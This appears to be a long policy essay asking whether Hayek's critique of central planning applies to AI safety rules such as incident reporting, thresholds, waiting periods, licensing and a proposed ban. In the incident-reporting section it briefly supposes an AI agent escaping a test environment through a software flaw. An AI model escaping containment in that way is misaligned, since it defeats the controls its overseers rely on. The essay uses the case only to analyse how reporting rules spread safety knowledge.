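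In his 1960 book, Hayek argued that the executive should be subject to legislative rules and judicial review whenever it coerces citizens, according to Miller's guide to the book, *Hayek's Constitution of Liberty*. A company that lost its licence could then ask a court whether the agency had followed the law. Judicial review would help most where the law is specific, since a judge can more easily check whether a model passed a test than whether it is "safe".

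*The Road to Serfdom* (1944) also supports Andreessen's argument about Bootleggers. In its fourth chapter, Hayek observes that aspiring monopolists "regularly seek and frequently obtain" help from the state, and he denies that modern technology makes monopoly inevitable. He wanted every trade to be open to all on equal terms. These passages fit *Why AI Will Save the World* better than the knowledge problem would, but Andreessen doesn't mention Hayek in that essay.

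The same chapter also gives some support to the manifesto's claim that an economy is too complex to plan. Hayek wrote there that planning would be easy if one person or board could survey all the relevant facts, and that decentralisation becomes necessary as the facts grow too numerous. Andreessen's version is close to this 1944 argument, though Hayek put more weight on change in 1945.

The best passage for someone who distrusts forecasts of an AI catastrophe is in the Nobel lecture. Hayek complained there that the media had given "enormous publicity" to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, but had stayed silent when experts criticised it. The report had used a computer model to warn that growth could end in collapse. Prospect's complaint about the coverage of Hubinger's estimate is similar. Hayek thought the prestige of science could lead people to believe such a forecast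 more than they should. He did not say that forecasts of disaster are always wrong, and he relied on experts' criticism to reject this one.

### When an omission matters

An argument that cites Hayek can be sound even if it leaves out some of his views. If the knowledge problem is real, and a proposed agency would need knowledge it cannot get, then the agency will do badly whatever Hayek thought about factory smoke. A defender of the agency has to show that it needs less knowledge than its critics think, or that it can get the knowledge it needs.

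An omission matters if the missing claim limits the one a writer uses. The concession about experts is the clearest case, because it belongs to the same argument as the shipper and the tin. Without it, that argument seems to cover everything an official might want to know, rather than only the kind of knowledge a central body lacks. The passage on methods of production also matters, because it explains why a price control hides information an economy needs and a ban on lead does not. A writer who treats a safety test like a price control therefore needs some further argument. Omitting the gardener matters much less, since it is a comparison and proves nothing about any particular rule.

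The omission also matters when a writer relies on Hayek's reputation. Andreessen gives a list of names in place of notes and citations, and Thierer presents his essay as a lesson from Hayek. A reader who trusts Hayek might give their conclusions extra weight, and is entitled to know that he accepted rules on dangerous substances. Jezos and bayeslord did not name Hayek in 2022, so this problem does not arise there.

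Even citing all of Hayek's claims would not settle what he would have said about AI, because his admirers and critics interpret him differently. In *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, Vanberg finds a fundamental tension in his work over whether people should deliberately design and reform their institutions. A notebook page, *Hayek, F. A. von (1899–1992)* (2014), jokingly attributes his books to a profound social scientist and his evil twin, a right-wing ideologue, who sometimes share a paragraph.

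The political scientist Gareth Dale (2026) argues in *Of Bees and the Garden* that Hayek was closer to the advocates of growth than his image of the gardener suggests. Hayek denied that a free society has a purpose, but in Dale's view he gave it one in practice, economic growth. In 1960 Hayek called for a "sweeping-away of the obstacles to free growth", a phrase that would fit easily into Andreessen's manifesto. Dale also notes that Hayek distanced himself from some laissez-faire positions but did not object when people in the United States called him a defender of laissez-faire. Hayek is therefore partly responsible when readers remember his warning about planners but forget that he accepted restrictions on poisonous substances.

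## How "central planning" comes to cover any AI safety policy

Hayek defined central planning in 1945 as the direction of a whole economy by one plan. None of the AI safety policies now under discussion would do that. Yet their opponents apply the term, or Hayek's arguments against it, to measures as small as a duty to report accidents. They stretch the term this far through four habits of argument, any of which a writer can adopt without meaning to mislead.

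### Four ways to widen the term

Some of these writings treat any rule that depends on a forecast as central planning. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Hayek's 1945 essay and then objects that regulators "must guess at the pace and path of innovation". Bolt (2026) complains in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* that governments are regulating based on what might happen.

Safety law nearly always concerns what might happen. A fire code requires a second staircase in buildings, most of which never burn. Even the general tort law that *Law Proofing the Future* prefers needs foresight, because a court deciding a negligence case asks what harm a careful company would have foreseen. Writing a fire code requires knowing only that buildings sometimes burn and that the people inside have to get out. Hayek's planner had to foresee far more, such as how much tin every factory would need next year.

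A writer can also list very different policies together and attack them all at once. Thierer's list runs from nationalisation to 1,800 state bills, and Andreessen's list of enemies includes both central planning and risk management. Hayek's argument is strong against nationalising the laboratories, because officials would then choose research projects. It is weaker against an incident-reporting bill, which would have officials read reports, but a reader who sees both policies in the same paragraph may think the argument is equally strong against each.

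Critics of AI regulation sometimes treat the most extreme proposal as representative of the rest, as when Bostrom's idea of worldwide surveillance stood in for training licences in the 2023 Twitter Spaces conversation. They can argue that licences would lead to surveillance, but that is a prediction about politics and needs its own evidence.

The last habit is to treat a claim about safety as a claim to know the future. Clark does this in a headline that applies Hayek's phrase "the pretense of knowledge" to AI safety. Many people who want a slowdown argue from uncertainty instead. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column in the Irish Times, calls slowing down rational because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It also says the worries may turn out to be grossly exaggerated.

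Some warnings deserve Hayek's criticism, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists did. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks objected in May 2025 to a similar forecast that half of white-collar jobs would soon disappear.

### An older habit

Opponents of regulation were stretching Hayek's argument before the debate over chatbots began. In June 2023 Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate that for decades it had "provided the basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation". He gives no examples, but *Law Proofing the Future* cites two from 2014 in its footnotes. They are Thierer's book on permissionless innovation and an article by Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who called for "regulatory humility" because the future of technology is so hard to predict. When AI regulation came up, writers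 already had a general argument that they could apply to a bill without examining its provisions.

Acemoglu himself drew a different conclusion from Hayek, suggesting that people who want decentralisation may need to embrace regulation. He still thinks decentralisation is desirable but doubts the AI market will produce it, because Google and Microsoft are in the business of centralising information and a large share of humanity may come to rely on the same model.

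According to John Q's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), Andreessen has likened resistance to AI to Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk in front of a vehicle. Parliament wrote those laws for steam traction engines, which might scare horses, and dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz had built a petrol car.

The later history of British speed limits is more useful for thinking about AI. Britain gave cars a speed limit in 1896, raised it, and abolished it in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, mostly pedestrians and cyclists, and in 1935 the government set a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas. Deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first full year, though driving tests also became compulsory in 1935 and may explain part of the fall. To set the limit, officials had to know that fast cars kill people in towns, but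 not where anyone was driving or why.

### From incident reports to a ban

The same two questions apply to any AI safety policy: what the authority would have to know, and whether the rule gathers knowledge scattered among companies and users or replaces it with an official's judgement.

| Measure | What the authority must know | Effect on scattered knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and transparency | What counts as an incident, and which developers to cover | Gathers it |
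| Liability | What happened in one case, and what care was reasonable | Gathers it after the harm |
| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | What to look for, and how to read the results | Gathers it inside the company |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Whether a developer has met its duties, and how serious a risk is | Gathers it, but the Commission can overrule the developer |
| A 60 to 90 day wait | Which models are much more capable than the last, and which research makes AI more capable | Mostly leaves it in place, and delays its use |
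| Licensing, or a power to block training | Whether safeguards are good enough, sometimes before the model exists | Replaces the developer's judgement on whether to go ahead |
| The Sanders-Casar ban | Which systems are superintelligent or close to it | Replaces everyone's judgement about those systems |

Only the policies in the last two rows mainly replace other people's judgement with that of officials, and even these would let officials prohibit building certain things without letting them decide what the economy should produce.

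### An easy case: incident reports

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

Suppose a company discovers that one of its AI agents escaped a test environment through a flaw in widely used software. The office needs a definition of an incident and a way to receive the report. It does not need to know why the agent did it, how to fix the flaw, or what the fix will cost. The company's engineers know most of that, and they remain free to decide how to respond.

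The report is valuable because other companies may have the same flaw. Suppose each of five companies has a 20 per cent chance of encountering the flaw in a given year, independently of the others. A company that hears only about its own incidents then has a 20 per cent chance of learning of it that year. If all five hear about every incident, the chance rises to about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Companies could not learn this from prices, because an agent's escape from a test does not make anything more expensive in the way that a mine's closure makes tin more expensive.

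All this depends on the details reaching the other companies. From 2027, California's office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Hayek's complaint about statistics applies here, since an engineer could not tell from a total of four escapes in a year which program to patch. A Hayekian could reasonably ask California to share more, and faster. That would improve the rule, whereas Hayek thought no improvement could make Lange's board a good idea.

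Disclosure rules also have drawbacks. A company that looks less hard for incidents will have fewer to report, and published frameworks can become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as proof that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. These problems come from companies' motives, so they would remain even if the office understood AI perfectly.

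People can accept rules like mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection without being enthusiastic about regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that supermajorities in Congress may favour both, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls.

### Courts and inspectors

Liability requires the authority to know more, but only about one case at a time and after the harm has happened. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives another reason to prefer liability: an audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, while liability "scales with what a product does".

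Dean Ball, who opposes almost all AI regulation, is much less keen on courts. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he says he especially despises the idea of judges and juries second-guessing how companies design algorithms. He has a point about knowledge, because a jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care in training a model has to judge engineering it has never seen before, and its verdict will influence every other developer. Courts gather knowledge better than a planner does, but they still have to make some technical judgements as outsiders.

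Evaluators who work inside AI companies can pick up some of the local knowledge that Hayek's central planner never received. They might learn, for example, that engineers routinely switch off a monitoring tool because it slows their work, which no annual report would mention. In September Amodei proposed giving evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, comparing the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site.

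An evaluator inside a company may not see everything. Zvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that officials are so far behind in AI expertise that they often don't know which questions to ask or which problems to solve. He concludes that governments should act urgently and with the industry's help. Officials would learn much more by putting evaluators inside the companies than by waiting, though a follower of Hayek could use the same facts to argue for waiting.

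### Where to draw the line

The European Commission has had stronger powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would usually act on evidence about an existing model, so it can test the model and question the developer before deciding, whereas a central planner had no equivalent way to check an estimate of next year's demand for tin.

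Accelerationists can reply that someone at the centre still has to decide which models count. This is a good objection, and the current thresholds illustrate it. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and draft legislation that Anthropic has circulated in Congress uses 10²⁵. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's complaint that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models, so the law would burden small developers.

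Sacks's number is also questionable. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply narrows this to most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. If that is right, California's threshold excludes several of the models it was meant to cover, and Sacks's threshold of 10²⁷ would exclude most of Anthropic's models.

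A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028. Hayek would not have been surprised that a single figure set by a government is a poor guide to what thousands of engineers are doing. How much this matters depends on the rule attached to the threshold. A developer covered by mistake would only have to fill in some forms under a reporting law, but a licensing law could keep its harmless product off the market.

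### A hard case: Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a plan for legislation on frontier AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", and asks for a law with five elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally;
- mandatory tests by government agencies or by auditors they license;
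- embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a significantly more capable model may not help build later ones;
- thresholds of capability, above which an agency can block training or release unless safeguards have kept up.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

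To enforce the wait, an agency would have to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last one. Tests can help with that. The agency would also have to decide which research counts. An engineer who uses the new model to fix an error in the training code may be making the next model safer, more capable, or both, and the engineer will usually know which better than the agency. But the agency would not need to know what the next model is for, who will buy it, or how the company should spend the 60 days.

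The wait is undemanding partly because it has little effect, since a company can continue its research with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research 25 per cent faster, the work done in 60 days with the old model would have taken 48 days with the new one (60 ÷ 1.25), so the company loses 12 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days.

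Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a simulation from the AI Futures Project to estimate the total delay over many generations of models. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written of gaining an extra year or two. The simulation forecasts something nobody has observed, so its exact numbers are not very reliable, but the explanation for the small effect is simple and probably right.

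Blocking a model is a much stronger measure, and it requires much more knowledge. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, says the combined powers come close to a "license to train", since the agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Hayek's 1968 argument about discovery applies strongly here, because nobody, including the company, knows exactly what a model will be able to do before its training run has finished. Only the agency's wrong guess, however, would bind the company's competitors.

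Suppose an agency examines 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the safe ones, so it blocks 9 dangerous models and 38 safe ones. These blocks do more good than harm if a dangerous model would cause more than about 4.2 times (38 ÷ 9) the loss from blocking a safe one. That condition is easily met if the dangerous models could start an epidemic, but it may not be if they sometimes give bad tax advice.

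The agency would have trouble learning whether its figures were right. Everybody would notice the dangerous model it let through, but the 38 safe models it blocked would never be built or never be released, so nobody would see them in use. Accelerationists are right that people learn very little from a halted experiment. An agency that hears about only one kind of mistake will also tend to become stricter than it should be.

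The agency could reduce the problem by blocking only a model's release, so that the company could still finish training it and study it under close guard. Companies could also try different precautions before a law requires one of them. Parekh reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. If another company tried waiting 30 days, people could compare the results. A legal minimum would end trials of shorter waits, though companies could still wait longer.

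### Will small rules grow?

Accelerationists also argue that a rule's size today matters less than what it will become. Amodei's plan gives them some support, because the wait is 60 to 90 days "initially" and the agency could lengthen it substantially. Ball compares regulation to brush building up in a forest, which someone has to burn off now and then.

The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how future politicians will behave, not an argument that regulators lack knowledge. Anyone who raises it is therefore also opposing a policy because of what might happen. The history of the British speed limit shows that rules can be loosened as well as tightened. Parliament raised the limit, then abolished it for four years, and introduced a different one when deaths mounted.

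Legislators can guard against a rule's growth by giving it an expiry date or by reserving changes to themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to choose policies that would be worth having even if AI never automates its own research. They rule out new regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, they find 23 measures that meet these criteria, including more transparency about automated research.

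### Licences and the ban bill

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes close to requiring a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and model weights if asked. The department could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress agreed. This addresses the accelerationist complaint that rules expand quietly, but worsens the complaint that thresholds are wrong, because a wrong one may stay in place for years.

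Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks calling a single proposal for pre-release testing both a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and an "FDA for AI", after the drug regulator. The two agencies need very different kinds of knowledge. A driving examiner applies a published test, while the drug regulator has to weigh the benefits of each new medicine against its dangers. Officials would need to know far less to run an AI licence that worked like a driving test than one that worked like drug approval.

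Sacks mainly fears that models would have to wait in a queue to be tested. If companies submitted three models a month and the agency could test only two, twelve more models would be waiting by the end of the year. That backlog would be a real drawback, but the agency could reduce it by hiring more testers, whereas no amount of hiring would have solved the problem Hayek described.

The most drastic measure is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei's plan: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Reason, which opposes the bill, reported in November that it would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

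Even this bill is not central planning, because a government that forbids one kind of machine does not have to decide what people should build instead, or how much steel and electricity they should use. It does have to recognise the forbidden machine, which is hard because whether humans can control a system depends on the system and on how good they have become at controlling it. A permanent ban settles whether humans can control a system while people are still working that out. The list of precursors makes the law easier to enforce, but it may cover systems already in ordinary use, as Reason's headline warned.

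The objection about halted experiments is strongest here. Supporters of the ban can answer that some experiments can be run only once, and that researchers could keep studying control with weaker systems. They would have to accept that such research might never show whether the stronger systems could have been safe. That is a serious drawback, and whether the ban is justified despite it depends on how likely and how large the danger is, which Hayek's essay on tin does not help to settle.

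### Knowledge and incentives

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios column, quotes Sacks's explanation that the new duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A $5 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion a year, and 25 per cent at one earning $20 million. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies, so the dispute is partly about where to set the threshold.

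Like Andreessen's complaint about Bootleggers, this argument is about incentives and does not depend on the knowledge problem. *Law Proofing the Future* treats the influence of interest groups on lawmakers separately from the limits of what lawmakers can know.

Even the history of central planning contains both problems. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as possible, so better data would not have saved anyone.

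The distinction matters because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. A government would prevent capture by keeping the industry away from its regulators, but would reduce ignorance by involving the industry. In Chalfant's article, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project argues for keeping the industry away, saying that AI companies should be subject to regulation but should not write it.

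Hot Air's attack on Amodei combines the two problems, claiming that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the expertise to audit them and that the outside auditors have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The first claim, if true, makes the second more worrying, because a government that depends on a few experts for its knowledge has trouble noticing when they are serving themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch.

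Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing does not always lead to regulatory capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Both points are true, and they show that policymakers should guard against capture without rejecting every rule in advance.

Sacks came much closer to Hayek in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and said that if their models scared them, they should slow down without waiting for Washington. This leaves the decision to the people with the knowledge, as Hayek wanted. Sacks added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous claims.

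But a company may know about a danger and still be unable to act on it alone. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei describes even a six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and the danger remains. A rule that binds every frontier company would let each act on what it already knows, without the government having to know it first. The same rule would also suit companies that only wanted less competition, which is why Sacks suspects a cartel. Outsiders cannot tell safety concerns from a wish for less competition without seeing what the companies see, which is a reason to want evaluators in the laboratories whom the companies did not choose.
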